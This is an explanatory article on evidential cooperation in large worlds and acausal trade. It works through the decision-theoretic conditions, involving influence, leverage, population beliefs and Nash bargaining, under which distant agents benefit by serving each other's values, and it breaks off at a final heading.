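# What agents can offer each other in acausal and evidential cooperation

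## How agents who never interact can benefit each other

In acausal and evidential cooperation, agents benefit each other without any message, payment or physical effect passing between them. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and goals, and to game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It starts from the claim that one agent's choice can be evidence about another's. Two people who reason alike and face the same problem will tend to reach the same answer, however far apart they live. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, combined this with the hypothesis that the universe is very large. He argued that people who care about distant civilisations can cooperate with some of their inhabitants, because taking those inhabitants' values into account makes it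 more likely that the inhabitants take theirs into account. Philosophers dispute whether this reasoning is sound. There is also a practical puzzle, since an agent who can send nothing to another seems to have nothing to offer.

### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

The argument begins with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose once, separately, whether to cooperate or defect, and each cares only about their own payoff. Oesterheld's version has the following payoffs, with player 1's first in each cell.

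| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 earns one point more by defecting, whatever player 2 does. If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 3 rather than 2, and if player 2 defects, player 1 gets 1 rather than 0. The same holds for player 2. If both follow this reasoning, they get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each by cooperating.

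Suppose player 2 is an exact copy of player 1 and decides in identical surroundings. If their reasoning is deterministic, they will make the same choice, so the two outcomes in which they choose differently are impossible. The players will get either 2 each or 1 each.

Decision theories disagree about whether this fact should guide the choice. Under evidential decision theory, an agent ranks each act by the outcome it should expect on learning that it will perform that act. Cooperating is conclusive evidence that the copy cooperates too, so it has an expected payoff of 2, against 1 for defecting. Functional decision theory also recommends cooperating, because the two choices are logically connected: both players run the same decision procedure, so it returns the same choice for both. The question-and-answer page *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* cautions that functional decision theory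 has no clear formalisation, so nobody knows exactly how the logical connection extends from full copies to near-copies.

In causal decision theory, on its standard reading, an act's value depends only on its effects. Player 1's act has no effect on the copy's choice, so player 1 should assign a fixed probability *p* to the copy cooperating. Cooperating is then worth 2*p*. Defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, which is larger by 1 for every value of *p*. The theory therefore recommends defecting, even against a copy.

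No experiment can settle this dispute, because it concerns the results of acts that nobody performed. If player 1 cooperates and gets 2, a causal decision theorist will answer that the copy was going to cooperate anyway, so defecting would have earned 3. Many philosophers hold the causal view. Oesterheld, who rejects it, cites a survey by Bourget and Chalmers in which about 30 percent of professional philosophers gave the causal answer to Newcomb's problem, the best-known puzzle of this type, and about 20 percent gave the evidential one.

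The standard worry about evidential reasoning is that it confuses signs with causes. In the smoking lesion case, a hidden condition causes both a liking for smoking and lung cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. Most people think that someone who enjoys smoking should then smoke, yet evidential decision theory seems to forbid it, because smoking is a sign of the condition. Defenders reply that the person already feels the urge to smoke, and that acting on the urge gives no further evidence of the condition. If this reply works, the example doesn't count against the theory, but cooperation is also limited, because a choice is evidence only about things the chooser doesn't already know by other means.

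Causal decision theorists have one way to cooperate with their copies. If they know they will be copied, they can commit to cooperating beforehand, which will cause every copy to cooperate too. This does not work with agents who already exist elsewhere and were not copied from one's future self. Cooperating with distant agents therefore requires a decision theory that considers more than causal effects, except possibly when those agents are in other branches of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics.

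### From copies to strangers with other values

Exact copies are rare, but the argument weakens only gradually as the players grow less alike. Oesterheld adapts a game that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter ran for *Scientific American* in 1983. Twenty people receive the same letter. Each can reply "C", which adds $2 to each other player's payoff, or "D", which adds $5 to their own. If all defect they get $5 each, and if all cooperate they get $38 each. Hofstadter argued that participants who know they reason alike should cooperate, because their reasoning will lead them all to the same answer. He compared them to schoolchildren dividing 507 by 13, who work out the answer rather than choose it. He called the idea superrationality.

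When two people are similar, one person's choice is evidence that the other will choose the same way, without guaranteeing it. This is usually called acausal influence. It is how much more likely another agent is to make a choice given that you make the same one, when no causal link connects you. It describes an agent's beliefs. If two near-identical agents each always make the same choice, a record of their past choices would show no correlation, because neither ever varies. Someone unsure what they will do next should still treat either one's choice as strong evidence about the other's.

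Among humans this influence is probably weak. When Hofstadter ran his game with friends and colleagues, fourteen defected and six cooperated, and some of the cooperators had reasons unrelated to superrationality, such as not wanting to go on record in an international journal as a defector. People on Earth also know a good deal about each other, so their own choices give them little further evidence about what others will do. In one of Oesterheld's variants, a postal worker who can predict replies almost perfectly tells a participant that 18 of the other 19 will defect, after which the participant's own answer provides very little evidence about the others' answers.

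Distance removes much of this interference. Nobody on Earth can observe civilisations beyond the observable universe or make ordinary bargains with them, and there may be a vast number of them. Cosmologists take seriously several theories that would allow for so many, including infinite space and eternal inflation, in which new universes with different physical constants keep forming. Oesterheld calls any of these a "multiverse", provided the world is large enough to contain many agents who think about such problems in a similar way.

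Cooperation changes what these agents do only if they also have different goals, because a distant copy who shares all of one's goals is already pursuing them. Oesterheld argues that agents can easily reason similarly and still have different values, because a decision theory can be applied to any goals. Even pure sadists who play the donation game for hours of torture instead of dollars would best achieve their own goals by cooperating.

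His main example has two agents in different parts of the multiverse. The first cares only about reducing involuntary suffering and lives where little of it is left. This agent can either reduce suffering a bit further, for a gain of 1 to its own values, or create a society of people who live happily, make art and do science, for a gain of 100 to agents elsewhere who value such things. The second agent cares about art and interestingness. Her world already has plenty of both, but it also has wars, lonely people and suffering wild animals, which she could help with while giving up little of what she values. If the two reason alike, then by creating the happy society the first agent gains evidence that the second relieves the suffering. The two acts are alike only in that both apply the policy of helping other agents' values when those values gain far more than one's own lose.

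Oesterheld called this multiverse-wide superrationality, but it is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL. According to Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL*, the basic mechanism is that one agent taking an action makes it more probable that another agent elsewhere takes the corresponding action.

### Correlation and prediction

Acausal trade is related to ECL and easy to confuse with it. In LessWrong's *Acausal trade*, two agents each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it, although they cannot communicate and may have no direct evidence that the other exists. They need not resemble each other. The trade works because each agent helps only if the other does, and each can predict the other well enough to know whether it will. An agent gains nothing by backing out at the last moment, because a good enough predictor will have foreseen this and withheld its own help.

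If A cooperates only when B does, and B only when A does, then A must work out B's decision, which requires working out A's own, and this can lead to an infinite regress. Oesterheld points to work by Barasz and colleagues, who showed in 2014 that programs able to read each other's source code can sometimes avoid this regress and cooperate. Humans have no comparable access to minds elsewhere in the universe. The EA Forum's *Acausal trade* calls the idea speculative, and writers on the subject mostly discuss it in relation to superintelligent machines.

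ECL does not require agents to model each other. An agent treats its own decision as evidence about what others who decide in a similar way will do, and it need not check whether any particular one of them will repay it. It may even have reason to help agents who cannot help it, since it may receive help from others whom it can never help. Oesterheld suggests viewing superrationality as the special case of acausal trade in which the agents' similarity supplies the link that prediction would otherwise have to create. In practice, ECL and acausal trade may be hard to separate. *Universes can specialize*, an online essay on what different universes should produce for one another, treats the distinction as unimportant for its purposes, because advanced civilisations practising ECL would probably simulate other universes anyway to learn what their inhabitants value.

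The two mechanisms differ in why an agent helps and whom it helps. Under both, an agent can help only through what it does in its own region, the part of the world it can causally affect.

### What it means to give something to a distant agent

Since nothing crosses between regions, a distant agent can gain from someone's help only if it has universe-wide values, meaning that it cares about what happens in places it will never reach. Something it values must also happen in the helper's region. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* illustrates this with aliens. We cannot help aliens who want to eat ice cream themselves. If they instead want there to be many green triangles in our part of the universe, because they find that funny, we can easily help by making green triangles.

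Oesterheld imagines a species, the Namuhs, as an example of agents we cannot benefit at all. They have art, science and humour, and they think about acausal cooperation even more readily than humans do, but they care only about Namuhs. Their bodies could not exist under our physics, and they are indifferent to simulated Namuhs, so no one in our region can make anything better by their standards. If they did care about simulations of themselves, someone here could benefit them by running happy ones.

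"Transferring resources" to a distant agent means spending local resources on what that agent values, or letting its values determine how part of the local region is used. LessWrong has a toy example of the latter. Time is the most valuable resource for one utility function, T, and space is the most valuable for another, S. An agent built to maximise T may be in a universe with abundant space and little time, where it can achieve little for T but could achieve a great deal for S. It can then run the algorithm for S instead of its own, provided that agents built for S run the algorithm for T in universes with abundant time. Each agent gives up control of a region that is of little use to it and gains the use of a better one that it never visits.

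Such a transfer can succeed and still produce no overall benefit. In another of Oesterheld's thought experiments, a queen who wants only paperclips rules one universe and a king who wants only staples rules another. Each has a hundred tons of steel. The queen could turn her steel into staples, which would benefit the king because he cares about staples everywhere, but she would lose as much from each ton as he gained. If both monarchs used all their steel for each other, neither would be better off than before, and the staples and paperclips would just be in opposite universes. Caring about distant regions makes it possible for agents to help each other, but it isn't enough to make the exchange worthwhile.

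### Goods that nobody can deliver

A commenter on *Universes can specialize* objected that division of labour in this world depends on moving goods to where people want them, and could not see how a good made in another universe benefits anyone here if it cannot be brought here. The author agreed that the proposal depends on people caring about goods in other universes, but replied that the author does care and expects many others to.

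That reply applies only to goods that someone is glad to have exist, such as happy lives or the absence of torture. It doesn't apply to goods that a person values only for having or using them, since bread baked in another universe feeds nobody in this one. How many agents want things to exist at a distance, and how strongly, is an empirical question. As noted on LessWrong, people already mind the suffering of strangers in faraway countries and of the long dead, and may even regret the destruction of an ancient artefact while unsure that it ever existed. These examples show that such concern is real, but not how strong it is. Oesterheld notes that most people in rich countries would rescue a child drowning in a nearby pond but give fairly little to charity, and prefer local causes when they do give. He infers that concern for others fades with distance. The more an agent's concern fades in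 this way, the less it has to gain from help in another universe.

Another commenter objected that even if someone cares about every universe, their local decisions can't change what the others produce, so anything they devote to the others' values is lost. Causal decision theorists argue for defecting against a copy in the same way, treating the copy's choice as fixed. Someone who accepts the evidential answer to the copy problem will deny that the other universes' output is constant in the relevant sense, because their expectation of it changes with their own choice. If they accept the causal answer instead, they have no acausal reason to help, however much they care about the other universes.

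### The forms that help might take

For agents who do care, and who accept some non-causal decision theory, it is an open question how far they can help each other beyond devoting resources to each other's values. An agent could make a good that the other wants and that its own region can produce with few resources. *Universes can specialize* describes a hypothetical universe that is unusually good at making "diamonds" and makes them for diamond-lovers everywhere. An agent could also make a joint good, which several value systems find valuable. Oesterheld gives the example of a society whose citizens are both happy and virtuous, though he notes that other goods, such as a paperclip and a staple, may be impossible to combine. Or an agent could act on the other's behalf, by bargaining locally for an outcome the other would favour or by declining to exploit a value system that has no defender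 nearby.

In all of these, an agent makes something happen locally that a distant agent values. Oesterheld recommends a single policy that would cover them all, in which every cooperator maximises the same weighted sum of all the cooperators' utility functions. They can differ in leverage, which is the benefit to the other agent divided by the loss to the helper, each measured on that agent's own scale. The queen who turns her steel into staples has a leverage of 1, while the suffering-reducer who creates a happy society has, by stipulation, a leverage of 100.

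## When a possible benefit becomes a reason to cooperate

High leverage gives an agent a reason to help only if the agent also has enough acausal influence. The suffering-reducer who creates a happy society is certain to lose 1 while benefiting others by 100, but any return depends on that influence. If the influence is slight, the agent can lose more than it gets back, even when the sacrifice is small. Finnveden worked out how influence and leverage combine, first for two people and then for a universe containing very many people.

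### Alice and Bob

Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to give the other $3. They choose separately, and neither sees the other's choice. Each believes that paying makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to pay. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* (EDT is evidential decision theory) defines Alice's influence as the probability that Bob pays given that she pays, minus the probability that he pays given that she refuses. An influence of 50 points could mean a rise from 10 to 60 percent or from 40 to 90 percent. The starting level doesn't affect her decision, because money that Bob would have sent anyway gives her no reason to pay.

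If Alice pays, she loses $1 and expects an extra 0.5 × $3 = $1.50 from Bob, so her expected gain is $0.50. Bob's is the same. If the influence were only one third, each would expect an extra $1 from paying $1 and would break even. Below that, both should refuse, even though each would end up $2 richer if both paid.

In the asymmetric version, Alice can give up $1 to give Bob $5, while Bob can send Alice any amount but gives up a dollar for every dollar she receives. Each still has an influence of 50 points over the other. Because their options differ, it is less clear what making the same choice would mean. Finnveden's answer is that they choose between the same two procedures: looking for a deal from which both expect to gain and then carrying out their own part, or pursuing their own interest.

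Finnveden suggests a deal in which Alice pays her $1 and Bob sends $2.33. Alice's expected gain is 0.5 × $2.33 − $1, or about $0.17. Bob's is 0.5 × $5 − $2.33, which is also about $0.17. Bob gives up more than twice as much as Alice, but he stands to receive more. Both expect to gain if Bob sends any amount between $2, where Alice breaks even, and $2.50, where Bob does.

Finnveden picks $2.33 because it gives both players the same expected gain, which makes it a natural choice for people who can't discuss terms. Another natural choice is the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule in game theory that selects the deal with the largest product of the parties' gains. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, suggests that agents might converge on it. If we apply this rule to the expected gains here, Bob sends $2.25, which gives Alice an expected gain of about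 $0.13 and Bob $0.25. Both amounts lie between $2 and $2.50, so a disagreement about which rule to use would move a little money between the players without ruining the deal.

### The condition for two agents

The same steps give a general test. Let *v* be Alice's influence over Bob and *w* Bob's influence over Alice, each a number between 0 and 1. Let *L* be Alice's leverage, the amount Bob gains for each unit she gives up, and let *M* be Bob's. Alice gives up one unit and Bob gives up *k* units, where *k* can be as large or small as he likes.

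Alice loses 1. Bob's part of the deal is worth *k* × *M* to her, and by doing her own part she makes it more probable by *v*. She therefore gains if *v* × *k* × *M* is greater than 1. Bob loses *k* and expects *w* × *L* in return, so he gains if *w* × *L* is greater than *k*. For both to gain, *k* has to be larger than 1 / (*v* × *M*) and smaller than *w* × *L*. There is such a number exactly when

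*v* × *w* × *L* × *M* > 1.

For a deal to exist, the product of both sides' influence and leverage must exceed 1. The product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 3 × 3 = 2.25 in the first game and 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 × 1 = 1.25 in the second, so a deal exists in both.

Because the two leverages multiply, a high one can make up for a low one. Bob's dollars are worth no more to Alice than to him, so his leverage in the second game is only 1, and the deal depends on the fivefold benefit Alice can give. Neither the paperclip queen nor the staple king has such an advantage, and their leverages multiply to 1. Since influence cannot exceed 1, no degree of similarity could make an exchange worthwhile.

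The condition also avoids a problem with comparing different agents' values. There is no obvious exchange rate between Alice's utility and Bob's, so either leverage on its own depends on the units chosen. If Bob measures his gains and losses in units a tenth the size, Alice's leverage becomes ten times larger, because she now gives him ten times as many units, and his own becomes ten times smaller, because he gives up ten times as many. The product stays the same. An agent therefore has to consider both leverages together to decide whether a deal is possible, and can't just check whether its own is above 1.

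The two influences can also differ, because they depend on the agents' beliefs and the agents may have different information. Suppose Alice has seen strong evidence of what Carol will do but knows little about Bob. She then learns little more about Carol from her own choice, but perhaps a good deal about Bob. If Alice has influence over Bob but he has none over her, *w* is 0 and the two cannot make a deal.

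A third person can make the exchange possible. In one of Finnveden's examples, Alice has an influence of 0.5 over Bob, Bob has 0.5 over Carol, and Carol has 0.5 over Alice, with no influence in the other direction, so no two of them could trade alone. Each can pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice should send money to Carol, who has influence over her, because this suggests that Bob will send money to Alice, who has influence over him. Her expected gain is 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, as in the original game. Sending money to Bob would not help her, because it would suggest that Bob will send money to Carol.

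### Paperclips, staples and very many agents

Finnveden next gives Alice and Bob different values. Alice wants only paperclips and lives where a paperclip costs $6 to make and a staple costs $1. Bob wants only staples and lives in a distant region where both cost $6. Alice can make six staples for every paperclip she gives up, so her leverage is 6. Bob can make one paperclip for every staple he gives up, so his leverage is 1. Each has an influence of 0.1 over the other. The product of their influences and leverages is 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 × 1 = 0.06, which is far below 1, so no deal exists that both would want to follow.

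The result changes if the universe contains a huge number of paperclip maximisers in Alice's position and a huge number of staple maximisers in Bob's, which Finnveden calls clippers and staplers. Each agent still has an influence of 0.1 over each agent of the other kind. It also has an influence of 0.2 over each of the others of its own kind, who reason similarly but not identically.

Alice's own region is now a negligible part of what she cares about. She wants paperclips everywhere, and nearly all of them depend on what other agents do. If she follows the deal, she should expect more staplers to make paperclips, but also more clippers to make staples. Those clippers account for almost all of her expected loss.

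Suppose there are a million clippers and a million staplers. Under the deal, every clipper gives up one paperclip to make six staples, and every stapler gives up 2.5 staples to make 2.5 paperclips. If Alice, a clipper, learns that she will follow the deal, she should expect 100,000 more staplers and about 200,000 more clippers to follow it. The staplers make 250,000 paperclips and the clippers give up 200,000, an expected net gain of 50,000 paperclips. If Bob, a stapler, learns that he will follow the deal, he should expect 100,000 more clippers to make 600,000 staples and about 200,000 more staplers to give up 500,000, a net gain of 100,000 staples.

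The algebra follows the same path as before. Let *s* be the clippers' influence over one another and *t* the staplers' influence over one another, and let there be *m* clippers and *n* staplers. Alice gains if

*v* × *n* × *k* × *M* > *s* × *m*,

where the left side is what the extra staplers contribute and the right side is what the extra clippers give up. Bob gains if

*w* × *m* × *L* > *t* × *n* × *k*.

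Multiplying the two lines together removes *k*, *m* and *n*. What remains is the condition for large worlds:

(*v* × *w*) / (*s* × *t*) × *L* × *M* > 1.

For the clippers and staplers this is (0.1 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.2) × 6 = 1.5, so a deal is possible.

The number of agents affects the terms of the deal but not whether one exists. With equal numbers, each stapler must make between two and three paperclips for every six staples that a clipper makes. If there were ten staplers for every clipper, each stapler would need to make only a tenth as many, between 0.2 and 0.3. The clippers would receive the same total, with the work split among more staplers.

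The world must contain enough agents that each one's own region matters little. An agent has an influence of 1 over itself, and Finnveden notes that including this in the average influence over one's own kind makes the formula correct for small worlds too. With one clipper and one stapler, *s* and *t* are both 1, and the formula reduces to the two-agent condition. As the number of agents rises, the average falls towards 0.2. In this example, the deal becomes possible with 18 agents of each kind, but it would take many more if their influence were weaker.

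It also matters that the clippers are not exact copies of one another. If they were, each would have an influence of 1 over all the others, and even a million of them would face the same condition as Alice alone. They would all make the concession together, while only a tenth of the staplers' contribution would depend on it.

### Why relative influence matters

Halving every influence in the large-world condition doesn't change the result, because *v* × *w* and *s* × *t* shrink by the same factor. In a large enough world, weak influence therefore reduces expected benefits and costs together, so believing that one's choices are only very weak evidence about anyone else's is not by itself a reason to dismiss cooperation.

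Nguyen, Aldred and Wasil, in *Cooperating with aliens and (distant) AGIs*, illustrate this with a million agents, of whom 10,000 share any one agent's values. Each agent can take $1 for its own values or create $3 and divide it equally among all the agents' values. An agent's influence is 0.002 over those who share its values and 0.001 over those who don't. Taking the dollar adds about $21 to an agent's own values in expectation, only $1 of which is the dollar it takes itself. Creating the $3 adds about $30, nearly all of it from agents with other values. Cooperating is better here, but it would not be if influence over like-minded agents were 0.003. Taking the dollar would then be worth about $31 and cooperating slightly less.

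The important quantity is therefore an agent's relative influence, which is its influence over agents with other values divided by its influence over agents that share its values. In Finnveden's example, this is 0.1 / 0.2, or one half, for both groups. The table shows how much leverage the large-world condition requires as relative influence falls, assuming that both groups have the same relative influence.

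| Relative influence on each side | The two leverages must multiply to more than | If the leverages are equal, each must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1/10 | 100 | 10 |
| 1/100 | 10,000 | 100 |

Finnveden expects relative influence to be below 1 in most cases, because agents should have more influence over those who resemble them more. There could be exceptions. Someone might believe that hardly anyone alive before artificial general intelligence follows evidential decision theory, while many AI systems will. That person could have more influence over the average AI system than over the average contemporary. But the AI systems would have correspondingly little influence over that person's contemporaries, so the product of the two ratios should still be below 1. Finnveden thinks this holds in all reasonable situations but has not proved it. The two ratios are also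 beliefs held by different agents, so they need not be consistent with each other.

Researchers dispute how far below 1 relative influence lies. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. If that is right, ECL may give humans and early AI systems little reason to act differently. Nguyen and colleagues raise the opposing possibility that successful agents come to reason in similar ways whatever they value. They call the size of relative influence highly contested and take no joint position on it, though Nguyen thinks it is high enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

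Nobody has measured this ratio, and the values in these examples are favourable assumptions. The clippers and staplers can trade because Finnveden assumed that each group has twice as much influence over its own kind as over the other. If each had two and a half times as much, the product would be 0.96 and the deal would fail.

### What the condition assumes

The derivation assumes that every clipper is in exactly Alice's situation and every stapler in exactly Bob's, with the same options, potential losses and beliefs about influence. This must also be common knowledge: everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Otherwise an agent could not work out the deal and expect distant strangers to arrive at the same one. Finnveden is optimistic that cooperation would survive a fair amount of variation and uncertainty, but says fair deals would become harder to find.

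This assumption can matter a lot when agents disagree about how many of each kind exist. An agent may reasonably treat its own existence as evidence that agents like it are common, so clippers and staplers could each come to believe that they are more numerous. Suppose each side thinks it outnumbers the other by two to one. Alice now expects twice as much sacrifice from clippers for every stapler who helps, and Bob expects the reverse. The population ratios no longer cancel, so the product falls by a factor of four, from 1.5 to 0.375, and the two no longer both accept a deal they would have accepted under shared beliefs.

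Treutlein reaches a similar conclusion in a model with any number of value systems. An agent gains from a compromise if the benefits it expects from other types of agent outweigh the losses it expects from its own type's concessions, after weighting each type by how common the agent believes it is. Differences in these beliefs reduce the gains from trade, and an agent that is certain everyone shares its values believes it has nobody to trade with.

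Treutlein's model also assumes that an agent's utility is the sum of separate contributions from each region, and Finnveden's calculation likewise adds up paperclips across the universe. This assumption fits a total utilitarian, who wants the largest sum of well-being, but not someone who cares about average well-being across the multiverse, for whom the value of a new happy life depends on how well off everyone else is.

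At least one side must also be able to scale its help proportionally, so that twice the sacrifice brings twice the benefit. If Bob could send Alice only $5 or nothing, the product in the asymmetric game would still be 1.25, but he would give up $5 for an expected return of $2.50, so no deal would be possible. Diminishing returns are less of a problem. The condition then applies to each small additional exchange, and the agents should stop when the product falls to 1.

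Finally, each agent chooses only between joining the deal and pursuing its own values alone. Finnveden acknowledges that real agents could look for other arrangements. Some might do better in a smaller group, and a deal between two parties might harm a third. It is also unclear what an agent would do without the deal. Treutlein leaves this open, since ECL involves no actual negotiation that could break down. The answer affects leverage, because what an agent gives up by helping is measured against what it would otherwise have done. If Alice had intended to make some staples anyway out of kindness, they would not count as part of what she offers.

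### How the available kinds of help enter

Everything the agents can do for each other affects the condition through *L* and *M*. If staples took Alice as many resources to make as paperclips, her leverage would be 1 and the large-world product would be 0.25. Because staples take her fewer resources, the product is 1.5, with the agents' similarity and number unchanged.

Staples have to be cheap for Alice compared with the paperclips she would make for herself. If paperclips also cost $1 in her region, she could make as many staples as before, but she would give up a paperclip for each one, and the deal would fail. Halving what an agent gives up by helping raises its leverage as much as doubling the benefit, so an agent that can help while still getting most of what it wanted can have high leverage even if it gives only a modest amount.

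Improvements on the two sides multiply. If Bob also found a way to make six paperclips for every staple he gave up, the product would rise from 1.5 to 9. The deal could then still work even if each group had almost six times as much influence over its own members as over the other group.

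## Devoting resources or influence to another's values

The simplest thing an agent can offer is a share of its resources or of control over its region. If agents could offer nothing else, and every good took the same effort to make in every region, whether cooperation helped them would depend on how quickly extra resources became less useful for promoting their values.

### Why equal swaps gain nothing

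The paperclip queen and the staple king gained nothing by using all their steel for each other, and a partial swap is no better. Suppose each spends a share *g* of their 100 tons on making what the other values. The queen gets 100 × (1 − *g*) tons' worth of paperclips in her own universe and 100 × *g* tons' worth in the king's, which adds up to 100 for any *g*. Her values are linear, meaning that the last paperclip counts for as much as the first, so only the total matters to her.

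Even this result assumes that the king is certain to match her. In a world with many monarchs, the queen might believe that three quarters of them want paperclips and one quarter want staples. If they all keep their steel, she expects an average of 75 tons per universe to go into paperclips. If they all swap half, she expects 50. With linear values, she expects to break even on an equal swap if she thinks the two kinds are equally common, to lose if she thinks her own kind is more common, and to gain only if she thinks it is rarer. In that last case, a king who agreed with her about the numbers would expect to lose.

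Linear values also don't determine how much each monarch should give. A swap of 40 tons each is as good as a swap of 60 tons each, so monarchs who can't confer might choose different amounts. If the queen gives 60 tons and the king gives 40, she ends up with 80 tons' worth of paperclips and he ends up with 120 tons' worth of staples. Treutlein describes this problem but doubts it would arise in practice, because it requires two agents to have exactly the same constant exchange rate between their values.

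That shared exchange rate is also why the monarchs can't gain. Treutlein shows that when utilities add up across universes, agents can all do better if they face different exchange rates between their values, because each can shift a little towards whatever it gives up less to produce. The monarchs face a rate of one to one however they divide their steel. Diminishing returns can make the rates differ even between agents with identical abilities.

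### Diminishing returns within and across regions

Returns diminish when each additional unit of resources achieves less than the one before. An agent who wants to preserve species or cultures may save most of those in its region with a small part of its resources, but need enormous effort to save the last few. Someone who wants to reduce suffering can start with whatever is easiest to relieve, and might eventually have resources left with nothing to use them on.

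Suppose that two regions each have 100 units of resources, and that 10 units are enough to end all suffering in either. One region belongs to an agent who cares only about suffering, and the other to an agent who wants as many happy lives as possible and values each equally. Without cooperation, the first agent ends the suffering in its own region and has 90 units to spare, while the second spends all 100 on happy lives. If they cooperate, the second agent spends 10 of its units on ending suffering in its region, and the first spends its spare 90 on happy lives. Suffering then ends in both regions instead of one, and 180 units go into happy lives instead of 100.

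Only one of these agents has diminishing returns, which is enough for both to gain. Treutlein gives a less extreme example, in which Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5. Alice's utility is linear in resources. Bob's utility from *x* units in any one region is the square root of 2*x*, so he needs four times as much there to be twice as well off. If each spends everything on their own values, Alice gets 10 and Bob about 3.16. In Treutlein's compromise, each spends about 1.85 units on Bob's values and the rest on Alice's. Alice's utility rises to about 11.3 and Bob's to about 3.84. Bob does better even though the total spent on his values falls from 5 units to 3.7, because it is now spread over two regions.

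This works because Bob's returns diminish separately in each region. If they diminished with the total across all regions, he wouldn't care where the spending took place. Two agents like that, with equal resources, would gain no more from a swap than the queen and the king, because the swap wouldn't change either total. This kind of help can therefore benefit someone who wants a species to survive in as many regions as possible, but probably not someone who only wants it to survive somewhere, since in a very large universe it may well do so anyway. Treutlein's model leaves out values whose returns diminish across the whole multiverse.

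### Settling the terms

Treutlein chose the terms for Alice and Bob with the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the division of their resources with the largest product of gains. Gains are measured from the disagreement point, which is what each party would get without cooperation, here 10 for Alice and 3.16 for Bob. The compromise gives Alice a gain of about 1.31 and Bob a gain of about 0.68. A deal that left either of them with no gain would have a product of zero, so the rule excludes it. Because the gains are multiplied, the choice of units doesn't matter, as with leverage.

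Oesterheld had suggested that agents instead rescale their utility functions according to how widely each varies over the possible outcomes, then maximise the sum. Treutlein objects that this can leave a participant worse off than no compromise. In his counterexample, two players would each get 0 by pursuing their own interests. Their utilities vary equally widely, so the method simply adds them. It selects an outcome in which one player gets 3 and the other gets −1, so the second player has no reason to join. Treutlein agrees with Oesterheld that all cooperators should maximise the same weighted sum of utilities, since otherwise they miss possible gains, but he would choose the outcome first and derive the weights from it.

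Distant agents can't negotiate, so they need a rule that each would find independently. The Nash solution is a candidate because it follows from a few plausible requirements: nobody loses, no available gain goes unclaimed, neither the units nor the players' names matter, and removing options that nobody chose doesn't change the result. Treutlein's searches also found more than ten times as many academic papers on it as on its main rival, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which divides gains in proportion to the most each party could hope for. He acknowledges that Nash's fame and head start may explain this. The number of human papers is also weak evidence about what other civilisations would find natural. However, when the parties' positions mirror each other, both rules give the same terms.

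### Two types with square-root returns

Treutlein uses such a case to study how much agents would give each other. He imagines a universe with very many civilisations of two types, which have different values. All civilisations have the same resources and can divide them between the two value systems. Each has a belief about how common the other type is. As with the clippers and staplers, each civilisation's own region is too small a part of the universe to matter.

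Let *q* be the probability, in an agent's view, that any other agent is of the other type, and let *g* be the share of resources that every agent spends on the other type's values. With square-root returns, an agent's expected utility from an average region is

(1 − *q*) × √(1 − *g*) + *q* × √*g*.

The first term is what the agent's own type produces for it, and the second is what the other type produces for it. Without cooperation, *g* is 0 and the agent expects 1 − *q*.

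If each type thinks the other makes up half of all agents, the Nash solution has everyone give half of their resources to the other type's values. Half of a region's resources produce √0.5, or about 71 percent, of the value that all of them would produce. Each agent loses 29 percent of the value in regions that its own type controls, but gets 71 percent of the maximum in the others, where it previously got nothing. Its expected utility rises from 0.5 to about 0.71, a gain of 41 percent.

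Now suppose each type believes that only a quarter of other agents belong to the other type. Everyone then gives 10 percent. An agent expects about 95 percent of the maximum value in three quarters of regions and 32 percent in the remaining quarter. Its expected utility is about 0.79, compared with 0.75 without cooperation, a gain of only 5.4 percent.

The 10 percent follows from the large-world condition. Under square-root returns, leverage starts extremely high and falls as an agent gives more. After it has given 10 percent, a further small transfer benefits the other type by three times what the giver loses. After it has given half, the benefit and the loss are equal. An agent who expects three of its own kind for each agent of the other kind should stop at 10 percent, because three agents make the sacrifice for every one who repays it, and leverage must be at least 3 to make up for that.

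Weak correlation between the types has the same effect as rarity, and Treutlein argues that a model can include uncertainty about similarity in the beliefs about how common each type is. In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden guesses that a person's decisions give at least 10 percent as much evidence about people with different values as about people with the same values, though he is quite unsure of this number. If it were exactly 10 percent and both types were equally common, agents with square-root returns would each give only about 1 percent of their resources to the other's values.

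### The double decrease

Lowering the belief in the other type from a half to a quarter cut the gain to about an eighth of its former size. Treutlein credits the observation to Stuart Armstrong, who called it a "double decrease". When an agent thinks it is less likely to receive something in return, each unit it gives brings a smaller expected benefit. Its potential partners reason the same way and give less too, so the amount it might receive also shrinks.

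A simpler pair of agents shows both effects. Suppose each can raise the other's utility, and each further unit of benefit requires a sacrifice equal to the amount of benefit already given. Providing *x* units then requires a total sacrifice of *x*²/2. If both agents are sure that the other exists, each should provide 1 unit and give up half a unit, for a net gain of a half. If each thinks there is only an even chance that the other exists, each should stop at half a unit, because any further help would sacrifice more than it is expected to bring back. Each then gives up an eighth and expects a quarter in return. Halving the probability therefore reduces the net gain from a half to an eighth. A later LessWrong post calls such a neat formula for the sacrifice obviously unrealistic, so these fractions are only illustrations, but the two effects don't depend on the exact formula.

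A type can be rare and still gain from cooperation. In another of Treutlein's examples, both types agree that three quarters of all agents are of the first type and one quarter of the second. He uses a version of the Nash solution that weights each type's gains by how common the type is. Under this solution, agents of both types spend about 85 percent of their resources on the first type's values and 15 percent on the second's. The common type gains about 23 percent and the rare one more than 50 percent. The gains collapsed in the earlier case because each type believed that it was the common one, so neither expected the other to contribute much.

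### Logarithmic returns and "Paretotopia"

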